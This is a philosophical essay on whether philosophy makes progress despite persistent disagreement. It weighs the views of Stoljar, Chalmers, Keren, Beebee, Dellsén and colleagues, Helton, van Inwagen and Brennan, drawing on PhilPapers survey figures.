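We can state the problem of free will in much the same way, as three claims that can't all be true: the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, they never settle a free action, and people sometimes act freely. Philosophers haven't solved this problem because libertarians, compatibilists and those who deny free will each reject a different claim. They do agree that matter isn't extension and that deductivism is false. Stoljar's solved problems are therefore ones on which the field converged, so his argument directly challenges Chalmers.

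Stoljar thinks philosophers overlook such solutions because they expect a different kind. Faced with something puzzling, like consciousness, they look for a proof that it is a basic feature of the world, an account that reduces it to something else, or a reason to deny that it exists. Giving up a limit does none of these, so they don't count it as a solution.

A speaker at the 2026 Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP) conference argued that large language models may be able to contribute to philosophical progress, because if solutions follow recurring patterns, a system that is good at learning patterns might find some of them. But recognizing a boundary problem is easier than solving it, since its form does not show which of the three claims is false.

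### Successor problems

The obvious objection is that philosophers still argue about the mind, but they are now arguing about a successor problem, a new problem on the same topic that replaces a solved one. Once they had given up the idea that matter is extension, they could ask whether the facts of physics, chemistry and biology settle the facts about consciousness, and they disagree about that as much as ever.

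Stoljar replies that answers raise further questions in every field. If a historian discovers that the First World War caused the Second, people will go on to ask what caused the First and how exactly it led to the Second. It would be silly to tell her she had discovered nothing. If we counted an answer as progress only when it raised no further questions, no field would make progress.

He accepts that he would be in trouble if the successor were just the old problem in new words, because the old problem would then be as open as the new one. He distinguishes problems by the claims they depend on. Descartes's problem depended on the claim that matter is extension, which nobody who works on consciousness today assumes. So these are two problems, and philosophers can have solved one without solving the other.

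In a reply to Stoljar, Slezak says he thinks some disputes about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. He objects that Stoljar admits to avoiding historical evidence and so overlooks these disputes, in cognitive science as well as in philosophy. For example, in the 1680s Antoine Arnauld and Nicolas Malebranche argued over whether we perceive things directly or through ideas that stand between us and them. Three hundred years later, psychologists were arguing over whether someone who imagines turning a shape around is inspecting something like a picture in the head. The two disputes are recognizably similar, even though the psychologists drew on experiments and Malebranche drew on theology.

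Something similar is true of Descartes's problem. In 1641 Arnauld objected that Descartes's ideas of mind and body might be incomplete, in which case conceiving of one without the other would not show that they are distinct. Today's dualists often appeal to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no conscious experience. If zombies are possible, the physical facts don't settle whether anyone is conscious. The most popular view among philosophers in 2009, according to *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, was that zombies are conceivable but not possible (36%). Another 23% thought them possible and 16% thought them inconceivable. Philosophers now define the physical as whatever the sciences describe rather than as extension, but they are still divided over the step that Arnauld attacked, from what we can conceive to what is possible.

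Slezak therefore has the stronger argument on this case. By Stoljar's test, a problem counts as new once philosophers drop one assumption it depended on, but a problem can depend on several. Descartes's also depended on the step from conceiving to possibility, where most of the difficulty lay. Philosophers have refuted his argument as he stated it, which is a real achievement, but they have not settled whether its intended conclusion, that the mind is something over and above the body, is true.

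It is still a bit too strong to call the dispute about mind and body "essentially unchanged". Descartes thought that no machine could use language to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, and he took this as a sign that reason needs an immaterial soul. Dualists now rest their case on conscious experience, and few would rest it on language or reasoning. The dispute has therefore narrowed, though computers did at least as much as philosophical argument to narrow it.

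### Negative results and positive theories

Van Inwagen's remark that philosophers agree only on negative theses suggests another objection. Learning that matter is not extension, or that good reasons need not guarantee their conclusions, is only learning that something is false. Stoljar answers that boundary problems can't have any other kind of solution, because when three claims conflict, we have to give up at least one. He adds that giving up a limit has a positive side, since it widens our view of what is possible. David Stove compared rejecting deductivism, the view that good reasons must guarantee their conclusions, to waking from a nightmare.

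This is a fair answer for paradoxes, but negative results vary widely in how much they settle. Chalmers says philosophers are especially good at ruling out specific theories. One of his examples is David Lewis's formal argument that the probability of "if A, then B" is not, in general, the probability of B given A. Such a result answers a big question only when few theories are left. Philosophers who had ruled out Descartes's theory of matter, for example, still had many theories of mind to choose from.

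Philosophers also want theories of knowledge, morality and consciousness, and resolving a paradox does not give them one. Here Stoljar borrows another idea from Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to give information about what caused it. Other things being equal, such information is better if it is correct, specific, well supported, new, relevant to what the questioner wants to know and easy to understand, and if it corrects earlier mistakes. Philosophers rarely look for causes. When they ask what knowledge is, they want to know what it consists in. But Stoljar thinks we can judge their answers by the same standards.

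He thinks philosophers of mind have improved by these standards. His example is the idea that conscious states consist in being aware of properties. On this view, when you look at a ripe tomato, your experience consists in being aware of its redness. Philosophers with otherwise very different theories accept some version of this idea, and most who object do so only for some conscious states.

One difficulty is that Lewis's list includes correctness, so anyone who thinks the idea is false will deny that it is better information. Having better information also leaves a great deal unsettled. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey, 32% of respondents chose the most popular theory of perceptual experience, which holds that an experience represents the world as being a certain way, and 42% chose none of the four theories on offer. So philosophers may well have better information about consciousness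 than Descartes had, but no single theory of it has majority support among them.

### Doubts about how much philosophers disagree

Stoljar accepts that philosophers disagree about the big questions of today. Other optimists doubt that philosophers disagree as much as people think. In *Disagreement in Philosophy*, Cappelen (2017) argues that nobody has shown that philosophers disagree more than people in comparable fields. When he wrote, the PhilPapers survey covered only one year and one discipline, so it couldn't show whether disagreement had changed over time or differed from that in other disciplines. The 2020 survey allows some comparison over time, but still none with other disciplines.

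Cappelen also thinks that some of the recorded disagreement may be merely verbal. Someone who accepts physicalism and someone who rejects it disagree only if they mean the same thing by "physicalism". He points out that Chalmers himself has argued that verbal disputes affect almost all philosophical debates about questions like "what is free will?" or "what is knowledge?". Chalmers replies that a real dispute often remains after people clarify their terms, and that this is especially plausible for moral questions and the mind–body problem.

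We can check whether a dispute is verbal by restating it without the troublesome word. Suppose a compatibilist and a libertarian describe Allison's decision to walk her dog without using "free". If they agree on everything about it, including whether she could deserve praise or blame, they were disagreeing only about a word. But many compatibilists and libertarians would still disagree about what she could deserve if events before her birth had guaranteed her decision. So verbal disputes probably inflate the survey figures without accounting for most of the disagreement.

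Cappelen also questions the comparison with physics and mathematics. He sees philosophy as closer to the social sciences, and conjectures that the main questions of economics, psychology, sociology and political science divide people at least as much as those of philosophy. This doesn't contradict Chalmers, who deliberately left those fields out of his benchmark, and Cappelen offers no figures to support it. But if he is right, plenty of data is not enough to produce agreement, since economists and psychologists already have it.

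He also thinks philosophers worry too much about big questions. They agree more about small ones, and he considers these just as important. But Lewis Ross argues that many small questions are interesting mainly because their answers might help settle a larger debate. Philosophers could combine those answers only by relying on one another's findings, which Ross says they are reluctant to do.

In an abstract in the University of Bergen's *Titles and Abstracts*, Cappelen makes the much bolder claim that philosophers have answered, or nearly answered, many of the most important questions people can ask. In the same collection, Helen Beebee and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling argue against him that philosophy does differ from the natural sciences, because philosophers have no consensus on broad bodies of theory. The surveys support them on the lack of consensus, but some philosophers could be right about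 the big questions without having convinced the rest.

Frances, in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, tries to show what philosophers do agree on. He sorts it into three groups:

- Reasons claims say that there is a good reason for or against some view. Specialists agree, for example, that general relativity poses a serious challenge to the view that only the present exists.
- Basic claims are the ones philosophers find too obvious to mention, such as that a belief can be reasonable and still false.
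- Conditional claims say what follows if some view is true or false. A philosopher who doubts that we know anything may still agree that if we do have knowledge, we know some things independently of experience.

Frances guesses that over 90% of the relevant experts would accept most of his examples of the first two kinds. He could be right, but guesses like this need checking, given how many respondents in 2020 still chose justified true belief. His conditional claims are more mixed. One is that if consequentialism is false, virtue ethics is true. Someone who has already ruled out deontology could accept that, but no deontologist would. As Frances says, the "if" part has to include a lot before most philosophers will agree.

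He thinks these claims are substantial because some take students months to understand and took researchers years to establish. More recently, according to Daily Nous' *progress in philosophy*, he listed 200 facts that he says virtually all philosophers know and other people do not. He also thinks physicists could easily list thirty questions, some of them centuries old, that divide them as much as the PhilPapers questions divide philosophers. A survey of only such questions would make physics look like a failure.

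But Frances concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that occupied philosophers in 1915, and that those in 1915 rarely knew the answers to the questions of 1815. He thinks this is plainly not true of astronomy, physics, chemistry or biology. The concession is very close to Chalmers's thesis. Frances adds that a field can leave its leading questions open and still agree on a great deal, including which objections each answer must meet.

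### Williamson on accumulating knowledge

Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers accumulate knowledge much as other researchers do. In *Must do better* (2006), he argues that we knew more about truth and realism in 2004 than in 1964, largely because philosophers had learned to state their ideas with great logical precision. He grants that fundamental disagreement is conspicuous in most areas of philosophy, but says that the best theories in most areas also became far better developed over those forty years. He still thinks philosophers must do much better, and urges them to adopt standards of rigor inspired by mathematics.

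In later work, Williamson compares philosophers with scientists who build models. Biologists, who rarely discover universal laws, write down a simplified description of, say, foxes and rabbits, work out its consequences, and replace it when they have a better one. Philosophers do this too. In a standard model of knowledge, a person knows something if it is true in every possibility that her information leaves open. This model oddly implies that everybody knows all the logical consequences of what they know, and philosophers have since built models that avoid this. Stoljar (2019), in *Williamson on Laws and Progress in Philosophy*, agrees with the comparison but thinks, more generally, that scientists and philosophers both make progress by getting better information about what depends on what.

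If this is right, critics who say philosophy has made no progress because it has discovered no great laws are holding it to a standard that many biologists would also fail. But philosophers can build a better model of knowledge without learning whether the skeptic is wrong, or find a better argument about free will without learning whether we have it. Chalmers accepts Williamson's claim but thinks most of what philosophers have learned concerns smaller questions, the connections between ideas, and how arguments bear on conclusions.

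### Counting questions

Stoljar and Chalmers could agree on the whole history of the mind–body problem and still disagree about whether it shows progress. Philosophers stopped identifying matter with extension, but they are still divided over whether consciousness is physical. Chalmers prefers the broader question of whether the mind is physical, which was open in 1641 and is still open. Stoljar treats Descartes's assumption that matter is extension as part of the question Descartes asked, so he counts that problem as solved and today's as a separate, open one. But Chalmers counts the questions that were big at the start of a period, so if philosophers in the 1640s had listed the question in Descartes's terms, he would have to count it as settled.

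However, Chalmers's thesis compares philosophy with science, and counting problems more finely would add to the number that scientists have solved too. When chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were thought to release, they also disposed of every question about its weight and properties. By counting this way, Stoljar can show that philosophers have solved more problems than a short list of big questions suggests, but not that they have solved as large a share as scientists have. He claims only that they have solved "reasonably many", so he doesn't need to show that their share is as large.

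The coarser count is more useful to someone who wants to know whether argument could settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a machine is conscious. After almost four centuries, philosophers have found a false premise in Descartes's argument but have not yet agreed on an answer to the question he was arguing about.

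## The case that progress does not require agreement

Chalmers thinks philosophers have made progress on their big questions without converging on answers. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, he denies only that there has been large collective convergence to the truth on them, and he finds lesser kinds of progress by dropping one requirement at a time.

Philosophers have converged on some things, as in the move toward atheism, even if the convergence has not been large. Some people may also have converged on the truth without the rest of the field. Chalmers says that on his more optimistic days he can convince himself that he has. Cappelen thinks one person's success is enough. According to Dellsén, Lawler and Norton in *Thinking about Progress*, he compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a gold coin, who have found it as soon as one of them has. But the comparison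 works only because anyone can recognize a gold coin. If every searcher held up a different coin and nobody could test for gold, it would be odd to say that the group had found it, even if one of the coins was real.

Philosophers have converged substantially on smaller questions. Chalmers's example is the conclusion that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Edmund Gettier argued for this in 1963 with cases like the stopped clock, in which someone has good reason for a belief that is true only by luck.

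This result comes first on a list of thirteen that Grundmann, in *Progress and Historical Reflection in Philosophy*, thinks almost all philosophers accept. He notes that most of them are refutations of a theory or argument, and that the positive ones concern very specific issues. But a refutation can also be a positive discovery. In 1952 Max Black described a universe containing nothing but two exactly similar spheres. If such a universe is possible, then two things can be exactly alike, which refutes the principle that they can't. Gettier's result was less informative. It showed that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, but philosophers still disagree about what else it requires.

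Finally, philosophers may have come to understand the big questions better without answering them. This is progress if we don't require "convergence to the truth". Someone who has followed the dispute over the Origination Argument knows that compatibilists must deny that a free person has to be the ultimate source of her actions. She can know this without having any idea who is right. Chalmers agrees that philosophers have made a lot of progress of this kind, but he thinks their main goal is the truth.

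### Understanding as the goal

Keren thinks Chalmers ranks philosophy's goals in the wrong order. Keren argues that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems. He reports that a majority of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward this view.

Keren asks us to imagine that whenever a certain pattern of brain activity occurs in someone considering a philosophical claim, the claim is true. We could then find out whether moral realism is true by scanning people while they think about it. He also asks us to choose between two societies. Members of the first use ordinary arguments and come to understand the problems better, but probably never learn the answers. Members of the second learn the answers from brain scans but never learn why they are true. Keren would join the first, and says that most philosophers he has asked would probably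 do the same. He infers that they mainly want understanding.

This shows less than he thinks, because it is a choice about how to spend a career. A chess player might find it dull to work for a company that solves chess by computer, but still be eager to know whether White can always win. Philosophers who would never join the second society might still read all its announcements. People who aren't philosophers would have even more reason to. Someone wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat would learn a lot from a reliable "yes", even without an explanation.

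Keren's evidence from what philosophers do is better. Mathematicians often find new proofs of theorems already proved, which makes sense if they want to see why the theorems are true. Philosophers likewise spend a lot of time arguing for conclusions that almost nobody doubts. This would be a waste of effort if they cared only about knowing the right conclusions. So understanding is clearly one of their goals, though this doesn't show that it matters more to them than truth.

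Keren describes four ways to understand a problem better without agreeing on its solution:

- Philosophers can answer a smaller question that bears on it.
- They can realize that some neglected question matters. Since about 1960, for example, philosophers of free will have come to see the importance of asking whether people could change their practices of holding one another responsible.
- Someone can discover that two of her beliefs conflict and suspend judgment about both. She may lose a true belief this way and still understand the problem better.
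- People can replace a false theory with one that is closer to the truth. Copernicus was wrong that the Earth's orbit is a circle, but his followers understood the solar system better than people who thought the Sun went around the Earth.

It is hard to show that philosophy has moved closer to the truth, because philosophers disagree about which theories are closer. It is easier to check whether they understand a problem better. A compatibilist and a libertarian can agree that they both understand the problem of free will better than people did in 1950, and they can point to questions and objections that nobody had thought of then.

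### Positions that withstand examination

Beebee goes further than Keren in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy* (2018). She argues that philosophers do not and cannot know many of the substantive claims they make, partly because they disagree so much. She concludes that they should stop aiming at knowledge and look instead for equilibria that "can withstand examination". An equilibrium, in David Lewis's sense, is a set of opinions that fit together. In *What is the point of philosophy?*, she calls this view equilibrism and describes the surviving positions as a menu of options.

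Frankfurt's theory of free will shows how philosophy might progress without agreement. It implies that Allison is free even though she has been brainwashed. A compatibilist can accept this result or add that free decisions must respond to reasons. Someone who denies free will has to reconsider what she thinks about blame and gratitude. For Beebee, philosophers succeed when they work out such a position in enough detail to see whether it withstands scrutiny. Several incompatible positions may withstand it, and then disagreement is not a sign of failure.

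But this goal still requires philosophers to largely agree on which positions have survived, and they often dispute that too. Some think the brainwashing case refutes Frankfurt's view, while others think he can accept what the case implies. It is probably easier to agree that a position is coherent than that it is true, so Beebee's goal is more realistic than Chalmers's, but philosophers have not clearly reached it either.

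One might also ask why a philosopher should believe the position she has chosen if its rivals have held up just as well. *Philosophical Equilibrism, Rationality, and the Commitment Challenge* distinguishes three versions of this worry and argues that equilibrism answers only one of them. In *Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy*, Stoljar criticizes equilibrism, defending the view that philosophers aim to know the truth, and questions whether Lewis's remarks support Beebee.

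### Truth, knowledge and understanding

Keren and Beebee both replace Chalmers's goal. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, argue that even progress toward the truth does not require agreement. They ask whether disagreement about a question, in any field, would show that there had been no progress on it, and leave aside how much philosophers disagree. They think the answer depends on whether progress consists in gaining truth, knowledge or understanding.

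Suppose first that progress consists in gaining truth. On one version of this view, a field makes progress on a question when its experts' answers are closer to the truth on average than they were before. Imagine that ten experts all accept a theory that scores 0.4 on a scale where 1 is the whole truth, and five of them then switch to a theory that scores 0.8. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the field has made progress, even though its members used to agree and are now evenly divided.

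Dellsén and colleagues reject the objection that a field has no answer of its own until most of its members, say 80%, accept the same one. They reply that it would be arbitrary to count a rise in support for the right answer from 75% to 85% as progress, but not a rise from 65% to 75%. This seems right, but Chalmers could accept it, since he measures convergence by degrees and already counts a small amount of it as progress.

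Disagreement also limits how much of the truth a field can have reached. In 2020, compatibilism was the most popular view of free will, favored by 59% of philosophers. So at least 41% did not favor the correct view, whichever it is. Philosophers may have made progress since 1900, if a smaller share favored the correct view then. But they cannot get much further without agreeing more, because only one view is correct.

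Disagreement threatens progress more directly if progress consists in gaining knowledge. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as able as you are on the question. If many of your peers reject your answer, that is some evidence that you are mistaken, so you may not know the answer even if you are right. Philosophers dispute this last step. Dellsén and colleagues find it plausible, at least when experts are about evenly divided, but they deny that progress requires knowledge.

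Dellsén and colleagues consider a young science whose past theories have nearly all turned out to be false. Its researchers have good reason to doubt their latest theory too, so they don't know that it is true. But if it *is* true, they have surely made progress, and it would be strange to deny this because their predecessors failed. Dellsén and colleagues conclude that good evidence promotes progress by making people more likely to find the truth, but is not part of what progress is.

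This goes a little too far, because people can get closer to the truth by luck. Suppose philosophers chose their views on free will by tossing coins, and more of them happened to get the right one. Their answers would be closer to the truth on average, but hardly anyone would call that philosophical progress. The young science seems different because we imagine its researchers found the true theory by doing good work. So progress may not require knowledge, but it seems to require that people reach the truth partly because of their evidence and arguments.

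Lastly, progress may consist in gaining understanding. Dellsén and colleagues hold that understanding something means grasping, more or less accurately, what it depends on. Someone understands a car crash if she sees that the icy road and the bald tire contributed to it and the car's color did not. They suggest that a field makes progress when it publishes information that puts people in a better position to understand its subject. A clear defense of the correct moral theory would then be progress even if no moral philosopher, possibly not even its author, accepted the theory.

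On this account, disagreement does harm only by confusing readers. When experts contradict one another in print, a reader may not know whom to believe, and may suspend judgment and understand the subject no better. This is a large concession, because philosophers publish most of their disagreements. Keren's kind of understanding is easier to reach, since it includes knowing the rival theories and grasping the reasons for and against each. A reader can gain that from a book of opposing essays on free will without learning what free will depends on.

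Dellsén and colleagues admit that disagreement makes progress harder to detect. When a moral philosopher gives up deontology for utilitarianism, this is progress if utilitarianism is closer to the truth and a step backward if deontology is. They have therefore shown only that philosophers could be making progress while they disagree.

### Whether agreement would be a good thing

All this assumes that agreement would be welcome, but Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, doubts that we would learn much from it. She starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance, but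 if each has a 40% chance, the majority has about a 2% chance.

Smith argues that we have no good reason to think philosophers are more than 50% likely to be right on most questions, because people tend to favor evidence for what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. If philosophers reason like this, their conclusions will depend heavily on the opinions they started with, and they might agree only because they started with the same ones. Smith thinks this is less of a problem for technical questions, on which few people have strong opinions beforehand.

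If Smith is right, philosophers have lost less by failing to agree than Chalmers supposes. But the same bias would affect their judgments about which positions withstand examination, so it is a reason to distrust Beebee's menu of such positions as well as the majority view.

Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, makes the bolder claim that agreement among philosophers can be a defect. She imagines two lively, prolific communities of philosophers, each with perhaps millions of members over several centuries. In the convergent community, nearly everyone gives the same answers to the big questions. For example, they all think free will is compatible with determinism and argue only about why. In the divergent community, people defend almost every possible view, including that they themselves do not exist or that nobody else does. Whenever a consensus starts to form,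 a new generation overturns it. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the convergent community, but thinks the divergent one might be ideal.

Helton considers several ways to explain this reaction away. One is that we just prefer what we are used to, but many philosophers are embarrassed by how much they disagree and would like their field to be different. Another is that we assume the convergent community punishes dissent. Helton says the community still seems defective to her if everyone is free to speak, and even if they came to agree through compelling arguments.

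She concludes that either convergence on at least some big questions is a sign that a community has gone wrong, or our methods are so crude that nobody could ever reach agreement by using them well. The second possibility, which she calls philosophical primitivism, would explain why we find the convergent community suspicious. She thinks people who don't share this suspicion face the same choice, because they still have to explain why it is so hard to imagine a large community reaching lasting agreement for good reasons.

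Helton's claim is implausible for some moral questions. Nearly all philosophers now think slavery is wrong, and philosophy would not be healthier if half of them defended it. Helton can accept this, since she limits her claim to some areas of philosophy and mentions applied ethics as one where people want agreement. But these areas are hard to keep apart. Whether we have free will affects whether anyone deserves punishment, so it would be good to agree about free will too.

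Helton's reaction also has a simpler explanation. Arguments have rarely produced agreement on the big questions, so if we heard of a community that agreed on all of them, we would reasonably suspect some other cause, such as selective hiring or a narrow education. That suspicion would be reasonable even if agreement for good reasons would be an excellent thing. This explanation doesn't require primitivism either, because our methods could be slow and unreliable on big questions without being useless. Helton has not ruled this out, so her argument doesn't force us to choose between her two conclusions. But if primitivism is true, better arguments of the kind philosophers already use will not settle the big questions, no matter who makes them.

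### The charge of lowered goals

The main objection to these accounts is that philosophers failed to reach their goal and then chose an easier one. Chalmers says that settling for something less than truth involves "a lowering of our sights". In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Lewis Ross describes some philosophers as having retreated to the view that knowing the answers is not a primary goal. Similarly, a medical researcher who had never cured anyone could say that she only wanted to understand the disease, and her patients could reasonably object.

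Grundmann strengthens the objection by observing that astrologers can also make kinds of progress that have nothing to do with truth, such as raising new questions, drawing finer distinctions and solving problems within their own theory. So if philosophers point only to achievements like these, they have not shown that they are doing any better than astrologers.

One reply is that the modest goal of understanding isn't new. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that philosophy does not need definite answers to be valuable, and that it enlarges our sense of what might be true. This doesn't help much, because by then philosophers had failed to agree for more than two thousand years. Smith replies that understanding is not a consolation prize. People who want to protect democracy, for instance, need to be clear about what it is and why it might be worth protecting. This is a good reason to value understanding,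 but it doesn't show that philosophers never wanted more.

The best reply, from Dellsén and colleagues, is that philosophers can keep their original goal of truth and give up only the demand for agreement, which nobody wanted for its own sake. Beebee can't make this reply because she gives up the original goal. The reply also has a weakness, because agreement among experts is one of the main ways outsiders can tell that a field has found something out. Without agreement or an accepted test, philosophers may be making progress toward the truth but have no way to show anyone that they are.

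### Acting without an agreed answer

This matters most to people who need an answer to decide what to do. Suppose a legislature is rewriting its criminal law and wants to know whether offenders deserve to suffer for what they did. Philosophers of free will can help by pointing out that someone who denies free will may still support locking up dangerous people, much as we quarantine people with infectious diseases. They can warn compatibilists that they need to account for offenders who were manipulated or badly abused as children. They can also show that the legislators may all be able to support rehabilitation and crime prevention, and that the free will dispute matters mainly for whether to impose further suffering because offenders deserve it.

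On that remaining question, philosophers can offer several well-developed positions, with the best arguments for and against each. The legislators will understand their choice much better than before and may avoid choosing for some bad reasons, but they still have to choose. Beebee would let each legislator settle on whichever defensible position they prefer, but the legislature has to pass one law for everyone.

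## Whether disagreement shows that the arguments are bad

Suppose one of these legislators notices that compatibilists and libertarians have argued for decades without persuading each other. She might infer that the arguments on both sides are bad, or that nobody knows whether people have free will. These are different conclusions, because someone can know something without having an argument that would convince others. For example, a witness who saw a thief's face may know who he is but have only her own testimony to offer the jury.

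### Van Inwagen's test

Peter van Inwagen draws the first conclusion in *The Problem of Evil* (2006). To find a test of success, he begins by rejecting two that he thinks no philosophical argument could pass. As Fischer and Tognazzini explain in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (2007), the first requires an argument to force its conclusion on everybody. Robert Nozick said that when he was young he wanted arguments so strong that anyone who understood the premises and still rejected the conclusion would die. The second test requires an argument to convert a committed opponent.

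Van Inwagen's own test is easier to pass. In it, one person argues for a claim and another argues against it, in front of listeners who have no opinion or leaning on the claim. Everyone is as intelligent, honest and patient as possible and has unlimited time. An argument is successful if the first debater could use it to convince these listeners of the claim. AI debate is set up the same way, except that the judge is an actual person or AI model instead of an ideal one.

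According to Hu, in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, van Inwagen draws his ideal listeners from our own time and culture, so they start with our common beliefs, some of which may be false. A successful argument can therefore have a false conclusion. Van Inwagen accepts that an argument that space is infinite might have convinced an ideal audience in the eighteenth century and yet fail to convince one today.

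The test is attractive partly because it lets debaters use premises their opponents reject. A compatibilist can't dismiss the Origination Argument by saying that compatibilists deny its first premise, that a free person must be the ultimate source of her action. She has to give the listeners some reason to doubt the premise.

Van Inwagen thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis succeeds. His reason, quoted in Hanna's *Philosophical success* (2014), is that if one did, its conclusion would very probably have more support among philosophers than any substantive thesis has.

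Van Inwagen's main example is the argument from evil, which says that God would not allow the vast amount of terrible evil we find in the world. The opponent replies that God gave people free will because love requires it, that they turned away from him, and that he leaves evil in place so that they will understand what separation from him means and freely return. The argument fails if the listeners can't rule this story out, even if the opponent hasn't shown that it is true. The story assumes libertarianism about free will, which most philosophers reject, but van Inwagen thinks nobody *knows* it to be false. Given this standard, it is not surprising that no argument succeeds.

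### Ideal listeners and actual philosophers

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers agrees that philosophers rarely persuade one another but denies that this is much evidence of how ideal listeners would respond, because human beings are "simply too far from ideal". An argument might fail to persuade us because we were brought up to reject its conclusion or have built careers on denying it, and neither would affect van Inwagen's ideal audience.

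Most philosophers are also not neutral, so they are the wrong people to look at. Van Inwagen says that failing to convert committed opponents does not make an argument a failure, yet his evidence is a lack of agreement in a profession full of them. He could answer that philosophers were once students, many with no firm views, and that an argument with great power over neutral people would have won over one class of students after another. This is reasonable, but it concerns neutral *human beings* and leaves open whether better reasoners would see something the students missed.

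Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly, whom Chalmers cites in support, raise a further objection, which Hu describes in order to answer it. They argue that no argument could be more successful than an obviously valid one that leads from a few generally known facts to an important philosophical conclusion. But ideal reasoners would already know those facts and see what follows from them, so they would believe the conclusion before anyone presented the argument. Since no ideal listener could be neutral about the conclusion, the argument could never pass the test. McGrath and Kelly conclude that the test must be wrong.

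Hu replies that even a perfect logician can know two things without having connected them. People know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that mourners send flowers to graves, but few have concluded that mourners send reproductive organs to graves. McGrath and Kelly could answer that listeners with unlimited time would work through all the combinations. A thousand known facts make only about half a million pairs. Hu suggests that van Inwagen could give the listeners unlimited time and patience only once they become the audience. This may save the definition, though the listeners then sound more like very clever people who haven't yet thought about the question than like ideal reasoners.

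Hu also mentions a more damaging worry, that real people cannot know how an ideal audience would react. If that is right, we can't use the test to show that a philosophical argument succeeds, and van Inwagen can't use it to show that they all fail.

### Less demanding standards

Chalmers proposes a middle standard: an argument succeeds if it can persuade all competent agnostics. Competent people are highly but not ideally rational, and many human philosophers qualify. Actual disagreement is much better evidence about what would persuade competent people than about what would persuade ideally rational ones. Chalmers thinks few arguments for positive philosophical conclusions meet this standard, because the ablest philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions as much as other philosophers do.

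He is probably right, but partly because the standard requires an argument to persuade all competent agnostics. An argument that persuaded nineteen out of twenty would fail. Direct evidence is also hard to find, since the surveys mostly record the opinions of people who have already made up their minds. Chalmers notes that arguments move opinion more on questions where people start out neutral or only weakly committed.

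Hanna thinks van Inwagen's test is too strict in two ways. First, van Inwagen doesn't specify how much evidence the listeners should demand, but he often compares them to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors need that high standard because they are deciding whether to convict someone. People who are only deciding what to believe might reasonably accept a conclusion that is clearly more likely than not. Second, van Inwagen assumes that ideal listeners would all react alike. Hanna thinks that even unbiased and highly competent people could have different intuitions about the premises, so an argument might convince some of them and not others.

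He therefore proposes that an argument succeeds if *enough* ideal listeners would find that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. He leaves "enough" and "appropriate" open, so his account doesn't tell us which arguments succeed. But it does show that van Inwagen needs more than the survey figures to conclude that an argument fails. If 70% of philosophers accept a thesis, the 30% who don't are a sign that the arguments for it could be stronger, but they aren't enough to show that those arguments fail.

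Fischer and Tognazzini would count an argument as at least partly successful if it made a neutral listener somewhat more inclined to accept the conclusion. On this view, an argument that raised her confidence in compatibilism from 50% to 60% would have achieved something, even if she still wouldn't call herself a compatibilist. They also find it odd that van Inwagen rejects the first two tests because no argument could pass them, but keeps his own test even though he thinks no argument passes it either.

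Van Inwagen's conclusion also seems to undermine itself. "No argument for a substantive philosophical thesis succeeds" looks like a substantive philosophical thesis, so if it is true, he has no successful argument for it. It could still be true, but a neutral listener would have no compelling reason to believe it.

Most of this dispute is about what an argument must do to count as good. Disagreement is good evidence that philosophers have no arguments on the big questions that would persuade every competent person, but poor evidence that all their arguments are bad, because a good argument may give people some reason to change their minds without giving them enough. Ballantyne (2013) observes in *Knockdown Arguments* that philosophers often write as if their conclusions were proven. Disagreement would be less embarrassing for them if they claimed only to have made their conclusions more likely.

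### The reliability argument

Even if a few of the arguments are good, studying them may not be a sensible way to find the truth. In *Scepticism about philosophy*, Brennan (2010) considers a person who has no philosophical opinions and wants to gain true ones as much as she wants to avoid false ones. He argues that she has no good reason to take up philosophy, because she would probably end up with false beliefs. Brennan accepts that Kant may have been right about everything, but other philosophers have reached hundreds of incompatible conclusions, so if philosophy leads to the truth, "it is only because it leads almost everywhere."

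Simple arithmetic supports him on some questions. If exactly one of the listed answers on free will is right, no more than 59% of philosophers can be right about it. If one of the three main theories in normative ethics is correct, at most 25.9% of respondents picked it in 2009, since that was the share for deontology, the most popular theory.

Now suppose the newcomer ends up with the view of a philosopher chosen at random from the 67.7% who picked one of the three. She gains one point for a true belief, loses one for a false belief and gets zero for having no opinion. Her best case is that deontology is correct. Her chance of being right is then 25.9/67.7, or 38.3%, and her chance of being wrong is 61.7%. Her expected score is about −0.23, so she would do better to stay neutral.

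The argument is less convincing where one answer has a clear majority. In 2009, about 70% of the philosophers who chose one of the three views of free will were compatibilists. The newcomer's expected score is about +0.39 if compatibilism is true and about −0.68 if libertarianism is true. She can't tell which score applies without knowing whether compatibilism is true, which is what she wanted to find out.

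The result also depends on how she weighs being right against being wrong. If a true belief is worth two points to her instead of one, her expected score on the ethics question rises to +0.15 in the best case. Brennan recognizes this, and says that someone who cared only about true beliefs should pick a doctrine at random rather than remain neutral. He adds that such a person might even study philosophy, since philosophers could be twice as likely as other people to be right.

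*Unreliable philosophy* (2012), a reply to Brennan, asks whether there is anything better than doing philosophy as well as we can. This question is a serious problem for Brennan's advice whenever people have to act. Someone deciding whether to eat meat can refuse to have a theory of ethics, but she will still either eat it or not. If philosophers are even slightly more likely than chance to be right, she has some reason to consult them.

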